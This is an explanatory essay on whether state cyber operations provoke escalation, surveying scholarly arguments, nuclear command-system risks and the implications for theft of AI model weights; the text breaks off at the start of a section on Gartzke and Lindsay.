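# Do cyber operations provoke escalation between states? The evidence and what it implies for stolen AI model weights

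## What counts as a cyber operation and what counts as escalation

States constantly break into one another's computer networks, usually to get information such as diplomatic cables, weapon designs or the layout of a power grid, and occasionally to cause damage. Since the mid-2000s, scholars and officials have argued about whether such intrusions could push two governments into a war. The argument now extends to trained AI models, which are computer files that a rival state might try to steal. Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, sort the participants into "doubters", who think that cyber operations will not make a conflict meaningfully more intense, and "worriers", who fear that they will bring on more crises and wars, intended or not. The two camps disagree about the evidence, but they also sometimes answer different questions, because "escalation"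 can mean anything from a second hack to a missile strike.

### Spying and attacking from the same foothold

A cyber operation is a state's use of computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage a target. Cyber espionage copies information and leaves the target system working. A cyber attack disrupts, alters or destroys data or equipment. People often call both "cyber attacks", but espionage is not an attack under this stricter definition.

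Cyber espionage and cyberattacks are hard to tell apart from inside the target's network. *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* (Lin 2012) explains why by comparing the target to a locked file cabinet. An intruder needs access, meaning a path to the cabinet, and a vulnerability, such as a lock that is easy to pick. (Engineers call the tool that picks the lock an exploit.) The payload is what the intruder does once the drawer is open, such as photographing the papers in the case of espionage, or shredding or altering them in an attack. The two kinds of operation differ only in the payload, which the intruder can replace later. Spying software needs a channel to send back what it finds, and if that channel runs both ways, the intruder can use it to tell the software to erase the files it had been copying.

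Most serious attacks also begin with spying. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) describes the months or years of reconnaissance that an attacker usually needs inside the victim's network, which the US military calls "operational preparation of the environment". Stuxnet, the malicious code that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, followed earlier code that had gathered information on Iranian targets, and it was tailored so closely to those targets that it would have been useless against North Korean centrifuges. In Ukraine, where hackers cut the power to hundreds of thousands of people in 2015 and 2016, some evidence suggests that the first operation started as espionage and only later became an attack. Flooding a bank's website with traffic needs no such preparation, but it does little harm.

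A defender who finds an intruder therefore has to guess whether it is spying or preparing an attack. An intrusion into industrial control systems looks more like preparation for an attack than one into an email server, because control systems hold less information worth reading. A sudden rise in traffic between the hidden code and its owner might also be a warning, but routine spying can cause the same rise, and an attack can come without one. If the intruder said it was only spying, the defender would have little reason to believe it.

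### What makes a step an escalation

Many writers on cyber conflict borrow their definition of escalation from *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force. *Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. The threshold exists in people's minds, so the two sides can disagree about whether anyone has crossed it. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, for example, planners chose cruise missiles for one target purely because they suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of these missiles as a major escalation. Conflicts can also grow without any single step standing out, as when American submarines went from barely troubling Japanese merchant shipping early in the Second World War to destroying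 Japan's economy.

A conflict that begins with hacking can escalate in two ways. The hacking can get worse, with more intrusions, more destructive ones or new kinds of target. Or one side can answer a cyber operation with military force, which is escalation out of cyberspace. Healey and Singh rightly separate the two, because states can hack each other more aggressively every year without using military force.

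Morgan and colleagues also separate three ways in which escalation comes about.

- Deliberate escalation is a choice made for advantage. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to strangle the British war economy, knowing that it was crossing a line.
- Inadvertent escalation follows, unforeseen, from an act that somebody did intend. In 1950 United Nations forces advanced into North Korea, Washington dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, and China sent in its army.
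- Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody decided on. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

In the Korean and London cases, the Chinese government still chose to fight and the British still chose to bomb Berlin. "Inadvertent" and "accidental" describe the act that set off each reply. The distinction matters for prevention because threats can deter only a government that knows it is about to escalate. To prevent inadvertent escalation, Morgan and colleagues recommend telling the adversary one's own thresholds and trying to work out the adversary's. To prevent accidents, they recommend training, clear orders and control over one's own forces.

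### An intruder in a power company

Red and Blue are two hypothetical hostile states. An employee of a Blue power company types a password into a forged login page, and a team from Red's intelligence service uses the password to enter the company's office network. Over eight months the team copies emails, maintenance schedules and wiring diagrams. It also finds a route to the computers that engineers use to open and close circuit breakers, but it leaves the breakers alone. Then a Red patrol ship collides with a Blue one. In the crisis that follows, Blue's security agency checks important networks more closely than usual and finds the intruders.

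So far this is espionage, since everything still works. The wiring diagrams are also what a team would need to black out a city.

Blue's government can keep quiet about the intrusion. The company either removes the intruders or leaves them in place and watches them, and Red may never learn that Blue noticed. A government that cares a great deal about saving face may prefer this, and secrecy can also make escalation less likely, as RUSI's *A Cyber Operations Defence of the ‘Soft’ Sciences* (2026) points out.

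Blue can also name Red as responsible. Attribution means working out, and sometimes announcing, who carried out an operation. Investigators begin with technical clues in the code and logs, then add intercepted messages, human informants and the political background. According to Lin, the result is a judgement and never certain proof. In a crisis, Blue's officials already suspect Red and will easily find evidence that seems to confirm it, whether or not Red was involved. A third state could exploit that suspicion by making its own intrusion look like Red's, a route to war that Lin calls catalytic escalation. Red can also deny involvement. Deniability is a government's political freedom to disown an operation, which it can have even when the culprit is known.

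An indictment goes further than a public statement because prosecutors charge particular Red officers with crimes, although those officers will probably never stand trial if they stay in Red. Sanctions reach beyond individuals because Blue can freeze the assets of Red's companies or cut off trade with them.

Blue can also hack back. It might wipe the servers Red's team works from, which Blue would call self-defence and Red might well call an attack. It might also try to switch off part of Red's grid, but it could do that at short notice only if its own hackers had already spent months inside Red's power companies, which is the same kind of intrusion Blue is now complaining about.

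Lastly, Blue can fire a missile at the building where Red's team sits. The escalation is inadvertent if Blue fires because it expects Red to cause a blackout within hours, when Red only wanted to read the files. It is deliberate if Blue already wanted a reason to strike and used the intrusion as one.

The example is close to real events. RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes attacks on Polish energy infrastructure that hit office systems and physical industrial devices and could have affected the heat supply of almost half a million customers in winter. Those hackers went further than the invented Red team, which damaged nothing.

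Now suppose that Blue imposes sanctions and a week later wipes the servers. A researcher who counts only military force as escalation will say the intrusion did not escalate. One who counts more destructive hacking will say it did, because the hacking has gone from copying to destroying. Red's leaders may care little about losing the servers and regard the sanctions as the serious step. Under Morgan and colleagues' definition, that opinion alone makes the sanctions an escalation. Blue's leaders may date the escalation earlier, to the day Red's team first reached the circuit-breaker computers.

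Fischerkeller and Harknett, who study continuous competition between states in cyberspace, argue that policymakers and scholars have focused too narrowly on cyber attacks that might cause physical damage or deaths. The incident between Red and Blue would barely count by that standard. Governments also make escalation harder to identify by keeping their red lines vague on purpose, hoping that a rival unsure of the limit will stay well clear of it. A finding that cyber operations "do not escalate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which threshold the researchers used.

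### Nuclear command systems and AI model weights

An intruder in the networks that control nuclear weapons would alarm a government far more than one in a power company. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the sensors, links and procedures that a state uses to warn of attack and to order nuclear use. By one estimate, repeated in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the American version has about 250 separate systems, including radars, infrared satellites, hardened communications satellites and flying command posts. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, explain that these systems must meet an "always/never" requirement. A launch order from the president must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority. A cyber attack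 could in principle threaten either half, by blocking a genuine order or by corrupting the data behind a warning. As a safeguard, the United States checks warnings against two independent kinds of sensor, such as radar and infrared satellites. American defence officials have said that an attack on NC3 would be highly escalatory. Espionage there raises the power-company problem in its worst form, because whoever finds the intruder must ask whether the country is about to lose its ability to retaliate. Nuclear and non-nuclear forces also share some systems, which is known as entanglement, so the intruder may have been looking for something unrelated to nuclear weapons.

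Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Adjusting them until the model performs well takes a great deal of data, computing power and expert work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer because a thief can use them directly. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, so a state that is behind in AI could catch up to the model it stole as soon as it had the file and enough chips. The weights also reveal some of the techniques used to make them, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The same report notes that a company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, which it can't do with know-how spread across documents, conversations and employees' memories. Even so, protection of the weights is imperfect.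 Security reviews had placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three on a five-level scale, according to a December 2026 EconoTimes article relaying a Financial Times report.

A developer can also profit from a rival's model through distillation, which means training its own model on the rival model's answers. This transfers some of the abilities without copying any weights. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale and said that it had markedly cut the time and money they needed. Stealing the weights would give the thief the whole model. It would still count as espionage, because the victim's own copy would keep working, although the victim would no longer be the only one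 to have the model.

### Where researchers look for escalation

Researchers can't stage a real crisis between Red and Blue, so they mostly rely on incident datasets, survey experiments and wargames. Incident datasets list publicly known cyber operations, usually between rival dyads (pairs of states with a history of hostility), and record what happened next. They show what real governments did, but they miss cases in which the victim kept quiet. In survey experiments, researchers randomly assign people to read versions of a story that differ in one detail, such as whether a hack or a bomb caused a blackout, and compare how many in each group want to retaliate. This isolates the effect of that detail, but only on people answering a hypothetical question. In wargames, players, sometimes serving officers or former officials, make decisions over several moves in an invented crisis. Observers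 can hear the players' reasons, which the datasets don't contain, but the players know that their decisions won't kill anyone.

All three have trouble with the case that worries governments most, a military crisis between great powers. Buchanan and Cunningham pointed out in 2020 that no such crisis had occurred in the previous two decades, so the incident record can't show how one would unfold, and that surveys and simulations with American participants are a poor substitute for that evidence.

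## The case that cyber operations rarely lead to force

Rival states have hacked one another hundreds and perhaps thousands of times, but Erica and Shawn Lonergan, in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), knew of no cyber attack that a state had answered with military force. They ask why the hacking has not led to war. In the summer of 2021 President Joe Biden warned that if the United States got into a "real shooting war" with a major power, a cyber breach would be the cause, and American officials had been giving similar warnings for about a decade.

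Borghard and Lonergan's *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), an earlier paper by the same two authors, argues that hacking is a poor way for a state to escalate. (Erica Lonergan then published as Erica Borghard.) Their book attributes this to four features of cyber operations: they do limited damage, take long preparation, usually happen in secret, and can deprive the attacker of valuable intelligence. Other doubters add that governments treat hacking as a kind of spying, or that they have settled on limits without negotiating them. Some of these mechanisms explain why victims don't use force, while others explain only why attackers do so little damage.

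### Small effects and slow preparation

Malicious code acts directly only on data. It can break machinery or cut off electricity when these are controlled by computers, but so far the damage has mostly been small or brief. Erica Lonergan (2022), in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy*, points out that even Stuxnet did less damage than a minor precision missile strike, and that the 2015 blackout in Ukraine was short. At the time she knew of no cyber attack that had directly injured anyone. A government that has lost some files or a few hours of power has no deaths to avenge and little to gain from a war, so it chooses a milder response.

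If cyber operations rarely lead to force because their effects are weak, governments should not respond militarily to small hacks, and they should react more harshly as the damage grows. The first prediction holds, but the second is hard to check because there have been so few very damaging operations. The most obvious example is NotPetya, Russian malware that spread around the world in 2017 and cost companies such as Maersk, Merck and FedEx about $10 billion. Seven governments jointly blamed Russia in February 2018, and the United States sanctioned a limited number of people. The Lonergans rightly treat this restraint as strong evidence for their view. But $10 billion is a large loss, so weak effects can explain the mild response only if governments care far more about deaths than about money.

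The second feature, slow preparation, limits what a government can do with hacking at short notice. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, compares cyber attacks with bombing plans in The Record's *Wargames director Jackie Schneider on why cyber is one of 'the most interesting scholarly puzzles'*. A plan to destroy a building can stay usable for years because the building stays the same, but networks change constantly, so an attack that worked two hours ago may fail now. Even hackers who have spent months inside a power company's network therefore can't guarantee a blackout on demand.

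We should therefore expect cyber retaliation to be slow and modest. The Lonergans find that even in the most heated rivalries, replies stay limited and are often separated by long gaps. The first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also fit this pattern. Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit, hacked a company that supplied power to two million Ukrainians, but defenders stopped the attack before it caused an outage. An attack on the satellite internet provider Viasat succeeded, but Erica Lonergan judges that it did not meaningfully affect the Ukrainian military's ability to communicate.

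Deliberate restraint would produce the same slow, modest replies, so we can't infer from the pattern that the difficulty of cyber operations is the cause. That difficulty also limits only retaliation by hacking. A government with aircraft ready doesn't have to spend months gaining access to a power company's network before it retaliates. Slow preparation helps explain why hacking doesn't escalate into worse hacking, but states' reluctance to respond with military force must have another cause.

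### Secrecy and the choice not to respond

Everybody knows when a missile hits a city, so a leader who does nothing looks weak, and the attacker can't easily back down in public. By contrast, a government that finds a hidden intruder can keep quiet about it, as Blue could, and the attacker can stop without admitting that it started. The Lonergans think this gives both sides breathing room in a crisis. Schneider suspects that the investigation itself helps, because officials who must first work out whether a failure was an accident gain some emotional distance from it.

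On this theory, governments should react more mildly to hidden or deniable operations than to equally harmful public ones. Researchers can hardly test that directly, since the best examples never become public. The public cases do show that governments can exercise restraint even when an operation isn't secret. North Korea disrupted South Korean government websites, banks and media companies in 2011 and 2013. South Koreans could see the disruption, yet their government did little more than say or hint that North Korea was behind it. Deniability may still have contributed to the government's restraint.

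Secrecy also lets attackers leave the false trails that Lin warned about. In 2019 and 2020, a group linked to the Chinese government hacked Israeli targets while posing as Iranian. If Israel had believed the disguise during a confrontation with Iran, the deception would have made it worse. Secrecy helps leaders avoid a fight if they want to and have time to investigate, but it helps much less if they expect an attack within hours.

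### Hacking as spying

If Red's hackers open the power company's circuit breakers, engineers will find the hackers' route in and close it, and Red will lose a source of intelligence. If the software maker then fixes the vulnerability for all its customers, Red may also lose access in other countries where it was spying with the same exploit. Red's intelligence service will therefore object to an attack unless the gain is worth the loss.

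States that reason this way should spy far more often than they destroy, and should give up less valuable access first. The first prediction clearly matches the public record. But the reasoning applies only to the attacker, and it weakens when the attacker is about to lose access anyway. If Red expects Blue to find its hackers tomorrow, waiting has no intelligence value. The reasoning also weakens if a war is about to start and Red cares more about cutting power to Blue's cities than about reading Blue's emails next year.

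Joshua Rovner, a political scientist at American University who spent a year as a visiting scholar at the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, makes a broader version of the argument. In *The Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace* (2020), he describes competition between states online as largely an intelligence contest, an effort to steal secrets and exploit them for relative advantage. Governments have long been used to spying. They do it themselves, catch other countries' spies, and do not normally go to war over it. If hacking is part of the same contest, it should continue indefinitely, and states should respond to it as they respond to spying.

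States often respond to cyber operations with diplomatic measures rather than force. After Russia interfered in the 2016 American election, the Obama administration expelled 35 Russian diplomats and closed two facilities that it said were used for espionage. According to media reports, it considered hacking Russia in return but decided against it.

Rovner's idea of an intelligence contest covers sabotage and covert action as well as the theft of secrets, according to RUSI's *On the Promises and Consequences of the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*. That breadth is a problem because governments grudgingly tolerate the theft of secrets but may not tolerate a foreign intelligence service wiping a power company's computers. An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes espionage from covert action in its advice on Russia. It treats the SolarWinds intrusion, in which hackers reached government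 and corporate data through a software supplier, as espionage, to which the United States should respond by becoming more resilient. It treats election disinformation as covert action, which may also call for a signal to Moscow. Rovner, the political scientist Jon Lindsay and four others debated the limits of the intelligence contest idea in a *Policy Roundtable* for the *Texas National Security Review*. The analogy is convincing for espionage, which makes up most of what states do to each other's networks, but less reassuring about sabotage, the kind of operation most likely to provoke a military response.

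### Limits that nobody negotiated

In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* (2018), Fischerkeller and Harknett think that states have settled on a limit on cyber operations through practice. They borrow the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn's idea of "agreed battle", in which two enemies each hold back in ways that the other comes to understand, without a treaty or even a conversation. In their version, "agreed competition", states hack each other all the time but keep the effects below those of an armed attack.

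States have selfish reasons to stay under this ceiling. A destructive war in cyberspace would probably be long and expensive and bring few lasting gains. Going above the ceiling would also give the victim a legal argument for using conventional weapons in self-defence, under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. And states can gain a great deal below it without risking a war. China took data on the F-35 fighter, which saves it money on its own aircraft and helps it to counter American ones. North Korea stole money through SWIFT, the system for transfers between banks, and probably used some of it to help pay for its nuclear weapons.

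Kahn listed three ways to escalate a limited conflict: fight harder, widen the area, or draw in allies. Fischerkeller and Harknett expect the last two to continue in cyberspace, with states breaking into more systems and passing through more third countries' networks, while the severity of each operation stays under the ceiling. They call this interaction rather than escalation. A government that loses twice as much data every year might consider it escalation, and under Morgan and colleagues' definition, that government's view matters.

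The theory has had one fairly good test. In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted "persistent engagement", a strategy of continually contesting rivals' operations as close as possible to their source. Many experts feared this would cause a spiral of escalation, but Fischerkeller and Harknett predicted it would not. Four years later Erica Lonergan reported that the feared escalation had not materialised. However, Fischerkeller and Harknett had also warned that rivals might at first respond with alarming but unimportant operations to scare Washington into abandoning the strategy, and they advised policymakers not to lose their nerve. A burst of hostile hacking after 2018 would therefore also have been consistent with their prediction.

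Unwritten limits are also easy to misread. Fischerkeller (2018) accepts in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* that competition in cyberspace is still maturing and that states may disagree about which operations are acceptable.

### Failing to provoke is not the same as calming

Even if all of these mechanisms are real, they show at most that cyber operations seldom provoke anyone to use force. Some doubters go further and think that cyber operations calm crises, because hacking a rival gives a leader an alternative to bombing it. Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, base this claim on simulations and surveys and call cyber operations a "valuable escalatory offramp".

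The argument is that a leader under pressure to respond to a rival's provocation can use a cyber operation when sanctions seem too weak and an air strike too strong. The operation shows the rival that the leader is willing to act, but it kills nobody and both sides can pretend it never happened. The rival then has less reason to retaliate, and tensions ease. In 2019, for example, Donald Trump called off air strikes on Iran, and American media reported that the United States had hacked Iranian computer systems instead.

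People often conflate the claim that cyber operations rarely cause escalation with the claim that they relieve pressure between states. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a guide for governments from the think tank Interface, cites theory and evidence that cyber operations serve as "pressure relief" rather than as a means of escalation, as if the absence of escalation showed that they had relieved pressure. Writing for the Atlantic Council, Lonergan treats the claims separately. She finds little empirical support for the idea that cyber operations cause escalation, and only "emerging evidence" that they could help to de-escalate a crisis.

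Testing whether cyber operations provoke force requires a different comparison from testing whether they calm crises. For the first, a researcher can collect a large number of operations and see whether violence rose afterwards. For the second, the researcher has to know what the leader would have done with no cyber option. If the leader would have ordered an air strike, the hack may have prevented it, but if the leader would have sent a diplomatic protest, the hack made the confrontation worse. The hack must also replace the strike, rather than accompany it or delay it by a week. A thousand hacks with no military response would be good evidence that hacking doesn't provoke force, but they wouldn't show that it prevents air strikes.

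Iran's behaviour in 2018 shows how hard it is to establish the calming effect. When the United States left the nuclear deal that year, experts feared attacks on Americans in the Middle East. Within a day, observers noticed more Iranian cyber activity, mostly reconnaissance and searching for vulnerabilities. Erica Lonergan suggests that Iran was responding in an ambiguous way that avoided escalation. She may be right, but Iran may never have planned an attack for the hacking to replace. It may also have been gathering information that it wanted anyway.

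The relevant cases, cyber operations during militarised crises, are also rare. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* defines such a crisis as one that involves a stake of strategic importance, a heightened probability of war and time pressure. Most hacking between rivals happens when none of these is present.

The two claims are also in tension. The less a cyber operation achieves, the less reason a leader has to accept it in place of an air strike. It might still be enough if the leader mainly needs to show voters that the country has hit back, but voters can't give credit for a secret operation. Announcing it would solve that problem but make it much harder for the rival to ignore. Cyber operations can probably replace force in some crises where the leader was already looking for a way out, but that doesn't mean they calm crises in general.

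### Whether past weakness will last

The Lonergans argue that if using offensive cyber capabilities were likely to start a war, it should have done so by now, because states have used them since the 1980s, and ever more often. They are responding to the objection that cyber operations have been weak only because nobody has yet used a strong one. They contrast this record with that of nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since 1945, so people can reasonably argue that the world has just been lucky.

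A long record of cyber incidents without a military response can practically rule out a high risk of one, but not a low risk. Suppose there have been 1,000 incidents, each with the same independent chance of provoking a military response. If that chance were 1 in 100, the odds of seeing no such response would be about 1 in 20,000. If it were 1 in 1,000, the odds would still be better than 1 in 3. The incidents are also not equally dangerous. Most were espionage or brief disruption, and more of those would provide little evidence about the risk from a severe attack during a war scare.

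The doubters' better reply is that cyber operations are weak because of lasting features of hacking. Code has to work through data, networks keep changing, and an attack tends to reveal the attacker's access. But harm also depends on the target. The Lonergans cite a warning by Nadiya Kostyuk and two co-authors that once manual backup systems are scarce enough, a long attack on food production or distribution could kill as many people as a small nuclear strike. Preparation could also get faster if software takes over more of the work of finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. That would undermine the argument that attacks are too difficult to prepare, although an attacker would still lose intelligence by revealing its access.

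The Lonergans concede part of this, writing that people built cyberspace and can change it, and that the internet may split into separate national networks with unknown effects on escalation. Erica Lonergan also accepts that the risks may grow as great-power competition worsens, though she thinks hacking could just as well become a more important outlet for that competition. A more pessimistic article in Lawfare argues that the pattern of the first three decades may not continue in the fourth.

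### The exception for nuclear command systems

The Lonergans acknowledge that cyber operations could cause inadvertent escalation under a narrow set of conditions, especially when they threaten nuclear command, control and communications. The direct effect on a computer may be minor and temporary, but if a government believes that an intruder could soon stop it from launching its missiles, it has a reason to use them while it still can.

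Their chapter *Plausible Escalation Scenarios for the Future* (2023) extends the exception to conventional forces. It argues that the risk is greatest when operations seem to affect a state's ability to fight, especially once a war has begun. The Lonergans stress that these scenarios are hypothetical and depend on many things going wrong together, and they caution against overly pessimistic conclusions. They still want governments to fix vulnerabilities in their own nuclear command systems and to be more open about cyber operations that could affect such systems.

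## The case that cyber operations could start a war nobody intended

The Lonergans treat nuclear command systems as a narrow exception to a reassuring record, but many people who worry about escalation see that exception as the main danger. They fear that a government might go to war because of what it thinks an intruder is about to do, or because it doesn't know that an intruder has already weakened it. This argument doesn't depend on hacking doing much damage, and Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, find the sceptics of "cyberwar" generally persuasive.

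### Breaking in for defence

International relations scholars call it a "security dilemma" when a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel threatened and arm too, and everyone ends up less safe although nobody wanted a fight. Ben Buchanan, who later co-wrote *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, applies the idea to hacking in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017).

He starts from the slow preparation that the doubters find reassuring. A state that wants even the option of disabling a rival's network usually has to break in long before a war. Red may therefore enter Blue's systems in peacetime as a contingency, with no plan to attack.

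States also break into computer systems to defend themselves. According to a leaked document that Buchanan describes, the US National Security Agency (NSA) broke into five computers used by a group of Chinese hackers it called BYZANTINE CANDOR, in order to learn more about the group. The agency found the group's tools and information about its future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. American defenders could use these findings to protect their networks, but a Chinese official who discovered the intrusion would have had little reason to see it as defensive.

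The victim also has to consider what the intruder could do next. A defensive intrusion requires at least as much access as hackers needed to wipe computers at the oil company Aramco, at Sony and at the Sands casino company. Buchanan expects the victim's judgement to depend on how much it trusts the intruder, how important the network is, and how dangerous it considers intrusions in general. A victim that fears an attack might retaliate, or try to strike first.

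Rebecca Slayton, reviewing Buchanan's book in *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), objects to the common assumption that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. She thinks who has the advantage depends on the particular attacker and defender. Buchanan replies that the dilemma requires only that policymakers believe attackers have the advantage, and that many do.

The dilemma explains well why rivals keep hacking each other and why each finds it threatening, but it doesn't fully explain how they would end up at war. Jon Lindsay, who co-wrote *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* and is another of the reviewers, argues that the result may be endless trouble inside cyberspace with little effect outside it. Blue would probably consider force only if the intruder were in a network that Blue can't bear to lose.

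### Systems that serve two kinds of war

James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks that a conventional war could put such networks at risk without anyone meaning to. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, starts from the entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear missiles, but they also help to defend against conventional ones. Russian early-warning radars track objects in space as well as incoming missiles. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, add that China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry either kind of warhead. (Computing infrastructure shared between armed forces and AI companies could create a similar problem.)

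In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) calls a strike on shared equipment an "incidental attack" if it is meant to win the conventional war. He expects such attacks to become more likely and more harmful. China, Russia and the United States all plan to attack an enemy's command systems in a conventional war, and since the Cold War the United States has saved money by keeping fewer backups for its own systems. An incidental attack could lead to nuclear escalation in three ways.

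The most familiar is crisis instability, the pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing them. If the United States destroyed a Russian early-warning radar because the radar was helping Russia shoot at American satellites, Russia could take this for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. It might move its mobile missiles out of their bases, put bombers on alert or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and the United States could mistake any of these for preparations to strike. In an extreme case, Russia might fire a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but it might still disperse its missiles, and the United States could misread that too.

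Crisis instability is less of a problem for the United States, which doesn't currently fear that China or Russia could disarm it. Acton thinks the United States is still vulnerable to "misinterpreted warning". In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, he imagines Russia attacking American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles can get through defences in Europe. This would look to Washington like preparation for a nuclear attack.

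Acton's third route, the "damage-limitation window", can lead to escalation even if Washington doesn't expect a nuclear attack. If a nuclear war began, the United States would try to limit the damage by destroying enemy weapons before launch (counterforce) and intercepting the rest. Finding mobile missiles takes very good sensors and communications. If an enemy starts destroying these, American leaders may feel they must act while they still can. They might, for example, bomb anti-satellite weapons deep inside the enemy's territory. Acton later added a preface saying he does not think damage limitation would work against Russia or China, but his argument requires only that leaders be reluctant to give up the option, perhaps because nobody has made clear to them how badly it would go.

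The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Trump administration's statement of nuclear policy, made these dangers more concrete. It warned that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on these systems.

All three routes begin in a conventional war between nuclear powers, so they explain how such a war could turn nuclear but not how hacking could start a war in peacetime.

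### What hacking adds

Bombs and missiles can cause all the misunderstandings above. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes three more that are unique to cyber operations.

A government can mistake espionage for an attack. In a crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, Red badly wants to know whether Blue is preparing to launch, which is a defensive aim. Hacking Blue's nuclear networks can give Red a continuous view that satellites passing overhead can't. But if Blue discovers the intrusion, it knows that some of its defences have failed, whereas a state that hides its missiles under camouflage usually never finds out whether a satellite saw through it. Even if Blue were sure that Red was only spying, it might worry that Red was locating Blue's mobile missiles in order to destroy them.

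Malware can also spread further than its makers intended. Attackers often don't fully know how the target's networks connect, and they can't test the code on the real system without revealing it. Red might attack a network that serves only conventional forces and find that its code has reached a nuclear one. Every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has aircraft or missiles that can deliver both conventional and nuclear weapons, and the two networks may connect through these systems.

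Finally, a government can blame the wrong culprit. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into American nuclear systems, so American officials who found malware during a confrontation with one of them might blame it for malware that another had planted. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that hackers had entered its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, later said that people had assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Lin's catalytic escalation involved a third state that wanted to provoke a war, but in Acton's version the third party may have no such aim.

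Private hackers acting alone can do considerable harm. Szarejko and Arquilla (2021), in *Accidents and Escalation in a Cyber Age*, cite the case of Gary McKinnon, a British man who broke into American military systems in 2001 and 2002 to look for evidence of UFOs. He put about 2,000 computers out of action for days and compromised air defences and the Atlantic Fleet's logistics. Investigators can usually identify such people eventually, but a government in a crisis may have to decide how to respond before they do.

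If a warning system breaks down because a part has worn out, its operators may wrongly suspect hackers, especially if they would otherwise get the blame. Fear of hacking can also lead governments to make their weapons less safe in peacetime. They might remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, in case an enemy hacks the locks, or let lower-ranking officers order a launch if communications fail.

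Experts disagree about how vulnerable nuclear command systems are. Three Russian specialists writing for Carnegie (2017) thought the systems commanding strategic forces were probably too isolated and well protected to hack, though they considered the radio links to early-warning satellites more vulnerable. Another Russian scholar, Sergey Rogov, called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats to these forces. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, stresses that it is hard to get remote access to such systems and control them secretly. Acton's argument can still hold if the systems are hard to hack, as long as governments fear they are not, but it would be much weaker if governments were confident in their defences.

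### The same malware in peacetime and in a crisis

Acton expects governments to read ambiguous signs differently in a crisis. Some of that change is rational, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Blue's technicians find malware of unknown purpose in the network that carries missile warnings. Red may be preparing to attack that network, or the code may have a less alarming explanation, such as spying, a stray infection or a bored teenager. Before the discovery, in peacetime, Blue's analysts think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Red is preparing an attack. If it is, they have a 50% chance of finding malware, since a skilled attacker hides its code well. If it isn't, they still have a 5% chance of finding some. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of an attack now that they have found it:

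(0.001 × 0.50) ÷ (0.001 × 0.50 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1%

The discovery has made an attack about ten times as likely, but it's still improbable. Blue can take its time to investigate.

Now suppose that Red and Blue ships have exchanged fire, and Blue's analysts already put the chance of an attack at 10% before they find anything. If the other numbers stay the same, the calculation becomes:

(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 53%

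But the other numbers should change too. Red spies more during a crisis and Blue searches harder, so Blue will find more malware that has nothing to do with an attack. Let the chance of finding malware be 60% if Red is preparing an attack and 20% if it isn't:

(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25%

Analysts who forget to make this correction will think an attack is about twice as likely as it is. Even those who reason perfectly will be far more alarmed by the same code than they would be in peacetime.

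With the last set of numbers, Blue would miss a real attack 40% of the time, so a search that found no malware would lower the chance of an attack only from 10% to about 5%. Acton therefore thinks a state could reasonably suspect an attack with no sign of one.

A 25% chance is far too low to justify launching nuclear weapons, but it might well persuade Blue to disperse its missiles, and Red's analysts would then have to work out what that meant. The 25% figure also depends heavily on the initial 10%, which is a guess.

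### An advantage that nobody can reveal

In the example, Blue is dangerous because it has found something. Gartzke and Lindsay worry more about what happens when it finds nothing.

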